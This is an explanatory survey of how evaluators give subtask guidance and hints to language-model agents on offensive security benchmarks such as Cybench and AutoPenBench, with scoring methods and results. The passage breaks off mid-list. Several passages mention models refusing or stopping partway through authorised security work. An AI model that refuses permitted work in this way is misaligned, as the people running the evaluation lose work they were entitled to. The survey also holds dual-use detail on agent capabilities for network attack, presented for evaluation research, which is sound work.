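# Subtask guidance for language-model agents on multi-step security tasks

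## Security tasks, agents and the help an evaluator can give

A language model only produces text, but it can act as an agent when a program called a scaffold passes its commands to a computer, returns the output and prompts for the next command. AI companies, governments and university researchers test such agents on security tasks because a system that finds and exploits weaknesses without human help would be useful to both defenders and attackers of computer networks. The tasks are long, and an agent that gets stuck on one step usually fails the whole task. Because a series of failures shows little about what an agent can do, evaluators sometimes use subtask guidance, which means dividing a task into intermediate steps, called subtasks, and giving them to the agent one after another as it works. They may also give hints, which are any information about the solution that an agent working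 alone would have to find itself. In an unguided run, the agent gets only the task description and the final goal.

Experiments like these address three questions: whether guidance raises the share of tasks that agents finish, whether its effect depends on the agent's scaffold, and what a score measures when the evaluator has done part of the work.

### The agent loop

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, a collection of 40 security tasks for agents, write the loop as three operations that repeat at every step:

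- response and action = Act(memory)
- new state and observation = Execute(old state, action)
- new memory = Update(old memory, response, observation)

The memory is the text that the model receives, the action is a command, and the observation is whatever the computer prints in return. The loop ends when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. The model does not change during the loop, so a fact from step 3 is available at step 30 only if the scaffold has kept it in the memory. Zhang and colleagues' agent keeps only the initial prompt and the last three rounds, so each of its responses has fields for a plan and a log, where the model can restate older findings.

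Other scaffolds solve the problem differently. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents for penetration testing, an authorised simulated attack to find weaknesses in a system. Some of these agents do everything in one loop. Others divide planning, execution and summarising output among several instances of a model, each with its own memory. No single memory then has to hold everything, but some information is lost when one instance hands over to another. A hint enters such a system as ordinary text, and the scaffold determines which instance reads it and how long it stays in that instance's memory. As a result, the same hint will probably help some agents more than others.

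### Capture the flag and cyber ranges

In a capture-the-flag exercise (CTF), the organisers plant a weakness in a program, file or server and hide a secret string, the flag, behind it. The player finds the weakness, exploits it and submits the flag. People play CTFs for training and in competitions, in categories such as cryptography, web security and forensics. CTFs suit evaluators partly because a program can mark the answer by comparing two strings, as Ghanem (2025) points out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about the tests of Britain's AI Security Institute. Public competitions also provide a human benchmark, the first solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve a task. However, players publish their solutions, so a model may have seen them in training.

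A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must chain many steps to reach an objective. According to Ghanem, the usual CTF runs only on Linux servers, lets every machine reach every other, has few false trails and has nobody watching for intruders. A range can have separate network zones, several operating systems and monitoring software. Its evaluator can also check for an effect, such as whether data left the network, whereas a CTF checks only for a string. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) covers weaknesses in websites and movement through networks like a company's, with defences on some of the machines. The Last Ones, a range in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, with the steps grouped into 9 milestones. A milestone is an intermediate step that the evaluator records when the agent reaches it, and the agent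 need not know that it exists. Since 2023, UK AISI has moved from questions in a chat window to CTFs and then to cyber ranges, to keep pace with the models.

### What pass or fail leaves out

Marking each run as solved or unsolved works well enough when agents solve a fair share of the tasks, but it distinguishes agents poorly when their success rates are near zero. Suppose one agent has a 1% chance of solving any given task, another has a 3% chance, and each gets a single attempt at 40 tasks. The weaker agent will solve nothing about 67% of the time, and the stronger agent will solve nothing about 30% of the time. Both will score zero in roughly one comparison out of five, even though the stronger agent is three times as likely to solve any given task.

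Long tasks make matters worse because the probabilities of completing each step multiply. An agent with a 0.5 chance of completing each of five steps finishes the task about 3% of the time, and one with a 0.7 chance finishes about 17% of the time. An agent that always completes the first four steps but never the fifth gets the same score as one that can't complete the first. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, abandons pass-or-fail marking for this reason, and *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case for CTFs.

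One remedy needs no help for the agent at all: let it try again. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, then, as *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) has it,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 5%, ten attempts give 40%. In practice nobody knows p, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that putting the measured success rate into this formula gives a biased estimate. They make n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes and compute

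1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, drawn at random from the n, all turn out to be failures. One success in 20 attempts gives a pass@10 of 50%, against 40% from the simple formula.

The calculation must be done separately for each task and the results then averaged. Two tasks with success rates of 0% and 10% have the same mean as two tasks at 5% each, but after ten attempts the average is 33% for the first pair and 40% for the second. If p is zero, more attempts do not help. Chen and colleagues also note that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle pick the best of k results. In a CTF the marking program is that oracle, because it can identify the right flag among any number of wrong ones. Further attempts cost money but give the agent no information about the solution, so they are a useful comparison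 for hints.

### Elicitation

A model can also fail a task because of how the test is set up. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of in a test. The techniques in UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* include prompting the model to break a task up, giving it tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several responses, and using various scaffolds. An evaluator who skips this work may badly underestimate the model.

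METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do on their own, sorts agent failures by how easily they could be fixed (METR, 2024). It calls a failure spurious when a modest fix removes it and works for practically every task, such as when the scaffold cuts off the instructions, a tool crashes, or the model declines the task on ethical grounds. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A separate category, tradeoffs, covers cases where a fix that helps on one task hurts on another. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully may run out of budget before it finishes.

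These guidelines also suggest where elicitation ends and help begins. Facts and advice that could go in every task's prompt, such as how the tools work, count as elicitation. If the agent fails because it lacks a fact or hint specific to one task, METR counts the failure as real. By this standard, a list of subtasks is clearly help, because the evaluator wrote it from the solution to that task. Advice such as "read every file before you type a command" is harder to classify, because it would suit many exercises but waste the budget in a few. METR presents its categories as informed guesses from experience that have not been confirmed by experiment.

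*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a deeper difficulty. When a better scaffold or prompt turns failure into success, the result alone does not show whether the change revealed a capability the model already had or supplied a new one. The right amount of elicitation also depends on the attacker being considered, according to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which offers a template for arguing that an AI system lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Limited effort may be enough for an unsophisticated attacker, while a sophisticated one calls for tools, scaffolds and further training of the model.

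### Kinds of help

An invented puzzle shows how widely the amount of help an evaluator gives can vary. A folder contains a photo album, a locked document with the flag in it, and forty letters by the document's owner. The password is the name of the owner's childhood dog, spelled backwards. One letter names the dog, and another mentions the owner's habit of writing names backwards.

| Kind of help | What the evaluator does in the puzzle | What remains for the agent |
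|---|---|---|
| Order | Advises it to look for the password first and to open the document afterwards | Nearly everything |
| Location | Points to the twelfth letter | To see what matters in that letter |
| Content | Explains that the password is a pet's name spelled backwards | To find the name |
| Partial solution | Hands over a list of all the names in the letters, already reversed | To pick the right one and use it |
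| Correction | Steps in after the agent has typed the name forwards, and remarks that the name is right but the spelling is not | To reverse the name |
| Fresh memory | Clears the text of the forty letters from the agent's memory before the next step | The same work, with less clutter |
| Extra steps | Allows ten further commands with every subtask | The same work, with more room for error |

Real interventions mix these kinds of help. A subtask phrased as a question, such as "Which letter names the owner's dog?", gives the agent an order of work, but it also reveals that there is a dog, that the dog matters and that the letters are the place to look. An agent can answer the question wrongly and still benefit from having read it.

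Fresh memory and extra steps are easy to overlook as forms of help because they contain no information about the solution. If an evaluator allows twenty commands in an unguided run and ten for each of four subtasks in a guided run, the guided agent gets forty commands, twice as many. A higher score could then come from the hints, the extra commands or both, and separating their effects would require an unguided run with forty commands.

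METR lets evaluators patch a spurious failure in the middle of a run and continue from that point. This only repairs the test, whereas patching a real failure would solve part of the task for the agent. Ghanem reports that at UK AISI a person sometimes suggests things for the agent to try between commands. He describes the result as qualitative information about how close the agent is to a solution, which seems right because the help varies with the person giving it.

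Some researchers have tried to measure the help an agent receives. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first works alone and a user then gets involved step by step and records how. *The Agent's First Day* (2026) varies the hint on a single task outside security, giving the agent no hint, the correct input data, or the name of the right method. If the data help and the method does not, the evaluator knows where the agent was stuck. *TRACE* (2026) measures help with the Minimum Hint Rate. The evaluator gives the agent the opening fraction λ of a known solution and looks for the smallest λ at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, for example 90%. An agent that needs the first six steps of a ten-step solution has a rate of 0.6. The measure covers only help that starts at the beginning of the solution, so it cannot represent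 a hint about a difficult eighth step that leaves the other nine to the agent.

### Shown, scored and self-written subtasks

The word "subtask" is used in three largely unrelated situations. In one, the guided runs of Zhang and colleagues, the evaluator shows the subtasks to the agent. These runs produce two scores, both of which measure how the agent performs with help. The subtask-guided score is the share of tasks whose final goal the agent reaches, and the subtask score is the share of subtasks it solves, which serves as partial credit.

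An evaluator can also score subtasks that the agent never sees. Al-Kaswan and colleagues take checkpoints from published solutions and let the agent work without them. A language model then summarises the log of the run, and a further step judges which checkpoints the agent reached. The researchers compared these judgements with those of human raters. Because the checkpoints stay hidden, the partial credit measures unguided work. This method requires a known route to the solution. Each of their challenges has a single path to the flag, but an agent with a choice of paths could miss checkpoints and still succeed. *OSWorld 2.0* allows for this by comparing the final state of the computer with all the checkpoints, in no fixed order. A plain count of checkpoints also gives an easy step the same weight as the step on which the whole task depends.

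Some agents write their own subtasks. In PentestGPT, one of the systems that Peng and colleagues survey, the model maintains a tree of possible tasks and extends it as results come in. Self-written subtasks belong to elicitation rather than guidance, because no information has come from outside and the plan may be wrong, whereas an evaluator's list comes from a solution that works. The log can look the same in both cases, with the agent working through steps in turn. By METR's test, the fixed phases that some scaffolds impose on every task, such as gathering information first, are also elicitation, even though the designer has settled a little of the order in advance.

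## Cybench subtasks in different agents

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on Cybench. To find out how much the scaffold matters, they chose two of the strongest, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran both in four scaffolds, with and without guidance, and counted the best of three attempts. Every scaffold allowed 15 steps for an unguided run and 5 steps per subtask (about 21 per task on average) for a guided one, with at most 6,000 tokens (pieces of words) of input and 2,000 of output.

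### Four scaffolds

The baseline scaffold is structured bash. At each step, the model reflects on the last output, updates a plan, explains its next move, lists its past commands, and then issues one command. Each command finishes before the next begins. In the action-only scaffold, the model writes only the command. The pseudoterminal scaffold keeps the other writing but connects the model to a terminal that stays open, so the model can type into a running program or interrupt it. The web search scaffold also keeps the writing and lets the model search the internet instead of issuing a command.

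| Model | Scaffold | Unguided score | Subtask-guided score | Gain in points | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Structured bash | 17.5% | 17.5% | 0 | 51.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Action-only | 15.0% | 17.5% | 2.5 | 49.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Pseudoterminal | 20.0% | 27.5% | 7.5 | 49.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Web search | 20.0% | 20.0% | 0 | 49.9% |
| GPT-4o | Structured bash | 17.5% | 22.5% | 5 | 40.1% |
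| GPT-4o | Action-only | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5 | 44.4% |
| GPT-4o | Pseudoterminal | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10 | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | Web search | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5 | 42.1% |

Each task is worth 2.5 points, so the largest gain in the table is four tasks, and gains of 5 and 2.5 points differ by only one task. These differences are too small to rank the scaffolds by how well they use guidance.

Even the largest gain, four tasks for GPT-4o with the pseudoterminal, is weak evidence by itself. Each agent attempted the same 40 tasks with and without guidance, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many tasks it solved only with guidance and how many only without. The scores give only the difference between those two numbers. The evidence for guidance would be strongest if GPT-4o solved four tasks only with guidance and none only without. If guidance made no difference, each of those four tasks would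 be equally likely to be solved only with guidance or only without, and all four would fall in the same group with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. It would take six tasks out of six to bring this below the customary 5%. The evidence that guidance helps rather than hurts is stronger across all eight comparisons, since guidance raised the score in six and lowered it in none. But the comparisons share tasks and models, so they are not independent.

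Results also vary between runs. In structured bash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven tasks unguided, both with a single attempt and with the best of three. The two sets of seven can't have been identical, because when Zhang and colleagues weight each task by the logarithm of its first solve time, the single attempt scores 8.38% and the best of three scores 7.97%. GPT-4o solved five tasks with one unguided attempt, and seven with either three unguided attempts or one guided attempt.

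### Why the pseudoterminal gave the largest gains

The pseudoterminal lowered GPT-4o's unguided score from 17.5% to 10%, and guidance then helped that model more than it did with any other agent, largely because the score started so low. Guidance raised it to 20%, one task short of the 22.5% that guided GPT-4o reached with structured bash, so it mainly made up for the drop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, solved one more task unguided with the pseudoterminal, and guidance added another three. The resulting score is the best in the table and includes a task with a first solve time of 2 hours 3 minutes, whereas the model's other guided agents solved no task with a first solve time above 52 minutes.

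Zhang and colleagues suggest that the pseudoterminal and web search let an agent do more but also complicate its work, and that the complexity can outweigh the benefit. Log excerpts in their appendix support part of this. In the pseudoterminal, a model has to end each command with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter, or nothing happens. GPT-4o did this throughout one unguided attempt at a task named Urgent. In another attempt it left the character out, waited in vain for output and concluded that something was wrong with the terminal. It added the character eight steps later, then left it out again.

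The problem described as "complexity" was a missing newline. By METR's standard the failure looks spurious, because a scaffold that added the character itself would remove it. An agent that wastes eight of its 15 steps this way has more to gain from extra steps than one that wastes none, so the larger budget of the guided runs may account for part of GPT-4o's recovery. No run in the experiment separates the effect of the larger budget from that of the guidance.

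Claude 3.5 Sonnet always included the newline, and its logs support the claim that the pseudoterminal lets an agent do more. On Robust CBC, the hardest task in the collection, the model failed to connect to the task's server with structured bash. With the pseudoterminal, it stopped a slow network search, tried a narrower one and connected, but did not solve the task.

The explanation has less evidence behind it for web search. In unguided runs, GPT-4o solved one fewer task with web search than with structured bash, but that difference may be chance, and the published excerpts show only cases where searching helped. One excerpt shows how a tool and a hint can work together. A subtask asked GPT-4o to name a particular field in an access token, and the agent turned the question almost word for word into a search query. Without the subtask, it would first have had to realise that it needed to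 look this up. The excerpts are illustrations, and the appendix does not count how often any of these behaviours occurred.

### Partial credit and the final goal

GPT-4o answered sooner when it didn't write reflections. One task hides its flag in several pieces. The structured bash agent decoded one piece, noted that it was only a fragment, and kept looking until it solved the task. In all three action-only attempts, the model submitted the fragment as the whole flag. Action-only agents also repeated earlier commands without building on the results, which is unsurprising when the model keeps no log.

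Yet GPT-4o had its highest subtask score and its lowest subtask-guided score in the action-only scaffold. It answered 73% of the subtasks there, compared with 63% in structured bash, and its answers were only slightly less accurate (60% correct, compared with 63%). The haste that lost it a flag probably earned it credit on short questions, where a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. With the pseudoterminal, it answered only 54% of the subtasks and got 48% of those answers right, but it still reached more flags than in action-only.

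Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows the reverse pattern. Its subtask score stayed between 49% and 51% in all four scaffolds, while its subtask-guided score ranged from 17.5% to 27.5%. An evaluator who saw only the subtask score would have missed the effect of the pseudoterminal.

### Subtasks as a score in their own right

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) measures how well models perform as security agents mainly by the share of Cybench's 171 subtasks they solve. The paper comes from Alias Robotics, which sells the alias3 models it ranks against other developers' models, so it has a commercial interest in the result. Every model runs in the same simple agent loop, with one attempt and at most five steps per subtask. None uses extended thinking, the long reasoning that some models write before they answer. After each subtask, the agent learns the correct answer, so an early failure does not block later subtasks.

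Mayoral-Vilches adopted this protocol because whole tasks no longer separated the best models. In earlier tests on 33 Cybench tasks, with three attempts of up to 300 interactions each, alias3 solved 28 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 27. Under the new protocol, the best model solves only 56.1% of the subtasks, although each is smaller than a whole task and comes with guidance. The earlier results count whole tasks rather than subtasks, but the cut from 300 interactions per attempt to five steps per subtask presumably explains much of the drop.

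Zhang and colleagues also ran structured bash with one attempt and five steps per subtask, so the older models have the same kind of score.

| Model | Tested by | Subtasks solved, of 171 | Subtask score |
|---|---|---|---|
| alias3-max | Mayoral-Vilches | 96 | 56.1% |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mayoral-Vilches | 93 | 54.4% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | Zhang and colleagues | 80 | 46.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Zhang and colleagues | 75 | 43.9% |
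| Claude Opus 5.5 | Mayoral-Vilches | 50 | 29.2% |
| GPT-4o | Zhang and colleagues | 49 | 28.7% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25 fewer subtasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much older model from the same company, and only one more than GPT-4o. It had a budget of 200,000 input tokens and a longer memory, while the older agents saw only 6,000 tokens and three rounds. The newer model is unlikely to have weaker security knowledge, so the cause is more likely how it was run.

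### Why Claude Opus 5.5 scored so low

The run with Opus 5.5 covered 38 of the 40 task environments, and the two missing tasks could have only a small effect on the score. At the average of 4.3 subtasks per task, they would contain about nine subtasks, and full marks on all nine would raise the score only to about 34%.

The ban on extended thinking is another possible explanation. When Mayoral-Vilches turned extended thinking on, alias3-max solved one more subtask and Mistral Large 4 solved the same number as before. He did not repeat the test with Opus 5.5, which may depend on such reasoning more than they do. Although its subtask total barely changed, alias3-max completed 17 full challenges with extended thinking and 13 without it. With one run in each condition, it is unclear whether that difference is real.

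The step limit and the way the scaffold detected answers clearly hurt a different model, Kolibri-1, which Mayoral-Vilches examined more closely because it scored just 5.3%. Kolibri-1 ran out of steps without answering on 117 of the 171 subtasks, and 22% of its commands exactly repeated the previous one. Whenever it wrote "answer:" in ordinary text, the scaffold could treat what followed as a submission and close the subtask. This accounts for 41 of its 50 wrong answers, and in 27 of those cases the subtask closed before the model had run any commands.

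Kolibri-1 got four subtasks right under Cybench's original rule for finding the answer. Mayoral-Vilches re-marked the same transcripts with a stricter rule that accepts only a final line beginning "Answer:", and the number rose to nine. Nine may still be too low, because re-marking cannot restore the steps the model lost when a subtask closed too early.

Opus 5.5 may have had the same problems, but its score was reported without a comparable audit. Refusals may also have lowered the score. Mayoral-Vilches writes that frontier models sometimes stop partway through authorised security work, and Zhang and colleagues saw only rare refusals, all from two Claude models. The results do not include a refusal count for this run, so it is unknown how much of the shortfall comes from refusals, the step limit or misread answers.

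### Model, scaffold and budget

Mayoral-Vilches defends the small budget by arguing that success rises with more attempts, reasoning and steps, so a score published without its budget reflects the budget as much as the model. OpenAI, for example, reports pass@12, and Anthropic allows extended thinking. The objection is sound, but giving every model the same five steps still favors those that act immediately and answer briefly. A model that explores first may run out of steps when it is close to a solution. Mayoral-Vilches himself calls each score a floor, so a model with a higher score is not necessarily more capable.

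The score is better suited to comparing two versions of one model in the same setup. The smallest alias3 model solves 21.1% of the subtasks, while the open model that Alias Robotics trained it from solves 7.6%. Some of that gain may come from working better in this kind of agent loop, since the training data include records of security agents at work. Small differences are weak evidence even here. Mayoral-Vilches compared two variants of the small model using three full runs of each, and the 95% interval for the difference was −2.1 to +6.8 points. The alias3-max model leads Mistral Large 4 by 1.7 points, based on one run of each.

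Other evaluators choose scaffolds and budgets differently. *AgentCyberRange* runs each model in its developer's own scaffold where one exists, and allows 150 steps for weaknesses in websites and 500 for movement through a network. This reduces the risk that an unfamiliar scaffold holds a model back, but the result then describes the model and scaffold together rather than the model alone. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gives all models the same tools in its unguided Cybench runs, including a separate tool for submitting an answer, so a stray "answer:" in the text cannot end a run. It allows three submissions and averages three runs instead of taking the best.

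A subtask score therefore depends on the model, the scaffold and the budget. Keeping the same scaffold and budget makes comparisons between models repeatable, but someone still has to read the transcripts to find out whether a low score reflects a lack of skill or a problem such as the missing newline in GPT-4o's pseudoterminal runs.

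## AutoPenBench: a person supplies the subtasks

Zhang and colleagues wrote Cybench's subtasks before any agent ran, so a guided agent gets the same next question however it handled the last one. A person following the run can, for example, notice a mistake and tell the agent to correct it. Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AUTOPENBENCH*, tested this kind of help on 33 vulnerable systems. GPT-4o solved 7 of them on its own and 21 when a person supplied the subtasks, a much larger gain than with any of the four Cybench scaffolds.

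### The systems and their milestones

Twenty-two of the tasks are exercises like those in introductory security courses. They cover access control (who may do what on a machine), web security, network security and cryptography. The other 11 use vulnerabilities in real software that are listed in the public CVE catalogue. These date from 2014 to 2024, and all are rated at least 7.5 out of 10 for severity. Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, includes a working attack for each, so the agent has to recognise the vulnerability, choose the right tool and configure it, but does not have to invent an attack. Every task ends with a flag, and the reference solutions take 3 to 19 commands.

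Gioacchini and colleagues divide each solution into two sets of milestones. Command milestones describe what particular commands should achieve, such as finding the target machine or logging in to it, and each task has between 3 and 13 of them. Stage milestones group these into general phases, such as discovery, detection of the weakness and exploitation, which allows comparisons between tasks. The score for partial success is the progress rate:

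progress rate = command milestones reached / all command milestones in the task

An agent that reaches four of eight milestones has a progress rate of 0.5.

Different commands can reach the same milestone, so a program cannot mark milestones by comparing text. GPT-4o reads the log of the run with one milestone at a time and identifies the step, if any, that reached it. A person can then correct its errors. In the peer-reviewed version of *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Delsanto and colleagues (2025) report that this judge performs about as well as a human evaluator, though possibly only because the vulnerabilities are so well known. Errors by the judge would affect the progress rate but not the success rate, which depends on the flag.

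### The two agents

The autonomous agent calls the model three times at every step:

- summary = Summarise(task, memory)
- thought = Think(summary, last thought, last action, last observation)
- action = Act(summary, new thought, last action, last observation)

The scaffold then executes the action and adds the thought, action and new observation to memory. Gioacchini and colleagues separated thinking from acting because a model that wrote both in one call sometimes chose an action that did not follow from its thought.

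The assisted agent works in the same way within a subtask, but a person decides what the subtask is:

1. The person gives the agent a subtask.
2. Before each step, the model reads the subtask and the memory and decides whether it has finished. If it has not, it summarises, thinks and acts as above.
3. When it considers the subtask finished, or reaches a limit, it writes a report on what it has done and how things stand.
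4. The scaffold empties the memory and puts the report in place of the last observation.
5. The person reads the report and writes the next subtask.

The person never types commands for the agent, unlike the user of PentestGPT.

In a sample sequence, the person asks the agent to identify the target, then to get in as a particular user, then to look for a weak configuration, and then to keep looking. After the agent has tried to exploit a weakness, the person points out that it made a mistake and does not yet have full control of the machine, and asks it to correct this. "Keep looking" contains no technical information, but the agent can infer from it that its search is incomplete and that there is something to find. The correction is even more useful, because an agent working alone may not realise that its attempt failed.

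Only someone who knows the solution can reliably give such advice. Gioacchini and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a helper who knows the vulnerabilities, and they leave other kinds of human support to future work. Their experiment therefore does not show how much the agent would gain from a partner who was also searching for the vulnerabilities.

### How much the help changed

| Tasks | Number | Solved alone | Solved with help |
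|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| All exercises | 22 | 6 (27%) | 13 (59%) |
| Published vulnerabilities | 11 | 1 (9%) | 8 (73%) |
| All tasks | 33 | 7 (21%) | 21 (64%) |

On the exercises, the assisted agent solved all six tasks that the autonomous agent solved, and seven others. If help made no difference, the probability of a split this one-sided would be about 1.6%, by the same calculation used above for Cybench. The assisted agent also solved seven more of the published vulnerabilities than the autonomous agent did, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall result.

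Some of the individual gains may still be due to luck. Gioacchini and colleagues ran the autonomous agent ten more times on one of the seven exercises that only the assisted agent had solved. It exploited the weakness in 40% of these runs. They also write that it detected the weakness in only 30%, so one of the two figures is probably wrong. Even at 30% per attempt, at least one of five attempts would succeed about 83% of the time. For this exercise, a few retries might have helped as much as the person did.

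The stages show where the autonomous agent got stuck on the published vulnerabilities. Gioacchini and colleagues give each stage's success rate relative to the stage before, which translates into these numbers of systems:

| Stage | Reached alone, of 11 | Reached with help, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the target | 11 | 11 |
| Identifies the vulnerable software | 6 | 11 |
| Detects the weakness | 5 | 11 |
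| Exploits the weakness | 2 | 9 |
| Captures the flag | 1 | 9 |
| Submits the flag | 1 | 8 |

The text of both versions rounds the autonomous agent's detection rate to 50%, although five of 11 is 45%. It also gives 40% as the agent's failure rate in configuring attacks, but in the stage rates 40% is the success rate.

The autonomous agent failed on five systems at the second stage because it relied on a network scan's description of a service instead of examining the service itself. With a person's help, it detected every weakness. The help mattered in the later stages too, not only in directing the agent to the right place. Working alone, the agent captured one flag from the five systems where it had detected the weakness. At that rate, detecting all 11 weaknesses would have produced about two flags, but the assisted agent captured nine. This estimate is based on only five systems, which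 may not have been typical.

Help made little difference in cryptography. The only gain was on an exercise the agent had nearly solved alone, where it had recovered the key but left off the last two characters of the flag. Gioacchini and colleagues suspect that models have seen fewer worked solutions to cryptography exercises in training. The assisted agent also failed to intercept traffic between two machines, to find a service on an unusual port, and to get past a web application's input filter. On two other web exercises it kept trying the wrong kind of attack, in one case after finding the right point of entry. The helper presumably knew which attack would work, so either the subtasks did not reveal it or the agent could not carry it out.

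On the tasks they failed, the autonomous agent's average progress rate was 0.39 and the assisted agent's was 0.53. These averages cover different sets of tasks, 26 for the autonomous agent and 12 for the assisted one, so the difference does not show that help took the agent further on any given task.

### Which part of the help mattered

Unlike Cybench's guided and unguided runs, the two agents had the same step limits, so extra commands do not explain the gain. Each agent had 30 steps for an exercise and 60 for a published vulnerability. Gioacchini and colleagues state that these limits apply per task, and in their pseudocode the step counter does not restart with a new subtask. The assisted agent failed one task because it ran out of steps before it submitted the flag. However, it did get additional model calls to check whether each subtask was complete and to write the reports.

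The assisted agent differed from the unassisted one in several ways at once: it worked on smaller goals, started each one with a cleared memory, received information from someone who knew the weakness, and had its mistakes pointed out. Gioacchini and colleagues credit the smaller goals and the cleared memory in particular, but they did not test either one alone. Testing an agent that wrote its own subtasks and cleared its memory after each would show how much these two changes achieve without a person. Testing one with a fixed list of subtasks and the same clearing would show how much the person's reactions add. They compared the two agents using only GPT-4o, which they chose because it was the most reliable of several models on one easy exercise.

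The design of the autonomous agent gives some reason to doubt that clearing the memory produced most of the improvement. When the model thinks or acts, it sees only a summary and the last step, so a cluttered memory can mislead it only through the summary. However, *Shell or Nothing* (2025) found that what an agent reads from its memory can matter a great deal. The paper tested an agent called TermiAgent, which normally gives the model only the part of its memory relevant to the current goal. TermiAgent broke into 118 of a separate set of 230 systems, but failed on 79 of those 118 when its developers gave the model the whole record instead. No person was involved, so better memory management can produce a large gain without hints.

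Information about the solution also has a large effect on scores, and AutoPenBench's autonomous agent already had some. *Shell or Nothing* points out that the standard task descriptions contain hints. The description of one published vulnerability includes a working login, the flag's location and the tool to use. This conflicts with Gioacchini and colleagues' statement that the agent starts every real-world task with no details of the network and services. TermiAgent's score fell from 15 tasks to 8 with one model and from 15 to 10 with another when its developers cut every description down to the network to search and the goal of finding the flag. The 21% score therefore partly reflects hints, and the gap between 21% and 64% measures the effect of additional help.

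The effect of human guidance may also depend on the model. In a different test, *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) compares steps defined by an expert, steps the model plans itself, and fully autonomous operation. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 completed 100%, 46% and 20% of its steps in these three modes, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed 33%, 56% and 36%. The expert's steps seem to have helped GPT-5.1 and hindered Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is rough because the expert's plan had 9 steps and GPT-5.1's own plan had 13, so the same percentage can represent different amounts of work.

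Gioacchini and colleagues also did not vary the person helping the agent. The score would presumably have been higher with a more generous helper and lower with a stricter one. *VulnBot* (2025) describes an agent that can work with or without a person, but it reports only fully automatic runs because human participation adds subjectivity and variation that are hard to quantify.

### Newer agents without a person

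Several groups have since run the benchmark without human help. VulnBot, which plans its own subtasks, solved 10 of the 33 tasks with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. *Pentest-R1* (2025) reports that a small model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, solved 8 tasks (24.2%). *Shell or Nothing* reruns the benchmark's own autonomous agent with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4o. *xOffense* (2025) uses a version of the open model Qwen3-32B further trained on security material.

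| Run | Model | Exercises, of 22 | Published vulnerabilities, of 11 | Total, of 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gioacchini and colleagues, autonomous | GPT-4o | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Gioacchini and colleagues, assisted | GPT-4o | 13 | 8 | 21 |
| *VulnBot* | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| *Shell or Nothing*, benchmark's own agent | GPT-5 | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| *xOffense* | Qwen3-32B, further trained | 18 | 6 | 24 |

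GPT-5 and xOffense both solved more tasks in total than the assisted agent, but slightly fewer of those based on published vulnerabilities. Differences of one or two tasks mean little here, especially since the newer agents had more attempts at each task. GPT-5's score counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. *xOffense* describes its results as averages over five runs of each task, but every category shows a whole number of solved systems, which looks more like a best-of-five count.

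Both agents may also have learned from published solutions. The training data for xOffense include write-ups of more than 1,000 practice machines, although its developers say that none of the data overlap with the benchmark. Without this training, the same system solved 10 tasks. *Shell or Nothing* suggests that GPT-5 had seen the official AutoPenBench solutions, which use the benchmark's own agent. GPT-5 did much worse in other scaffolds, solving 11 tasks in TermiAgent and 3 in VulnBot, as one would expect if it remembered solutions written for the benchmark's agent.

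That pattern has other explanations. GPT-5 scored low with VulnBot at least partly because it wrote long, chained commands that VulnBot could not process. In the benchmark's own agent, GPT-5 solved all four cryptography exercises but only two of the six network exercises, fewer than GPT-4o had solved alone. Simple recall of the official solutions should have helped with both types. Running the same agent on new systems of similar difficulty, with no published solutions, would show how much of the score depends on memory.

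## Task trees: a fixed list of steps or a plan the model writes

The person who helped the agent in AutoPenBench knew the weakness in every system. A plan can also help an agent without revealing anything about the target, by listing the usual steps of a penetration test in order. Some agents write this plan themselves, while others must follow one that their designers fixed in advance.

### PentestGPT's tree

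*PentestGPT* (2023) began by testing bare models on 13 practice machines, whose solutions it divided into 182 subtasks. GPT-4 completed 95 of the subtasks (52%) but only five of the machines. The models failed most often because they lost track of earlier results. They also tended to pursue their latest finding and neglect everything else.

PentestGPT tries to prevent both problems by dividing the work among three sessions of a model. One session maintains the plan, another turns the next task into commands, and the third condenses the output. The plan is a task tree, defined as a pair T = (N, A), where N is a set of nodes arranged in a tree and A gives each node its attributes, such as its status. In practice it is an indented list of tasks marked "to-do", "completed" or "not applicable". The model works through it in a cycle:

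1. It writes a first version of the tree, which usually contains only information-gathering tasks.
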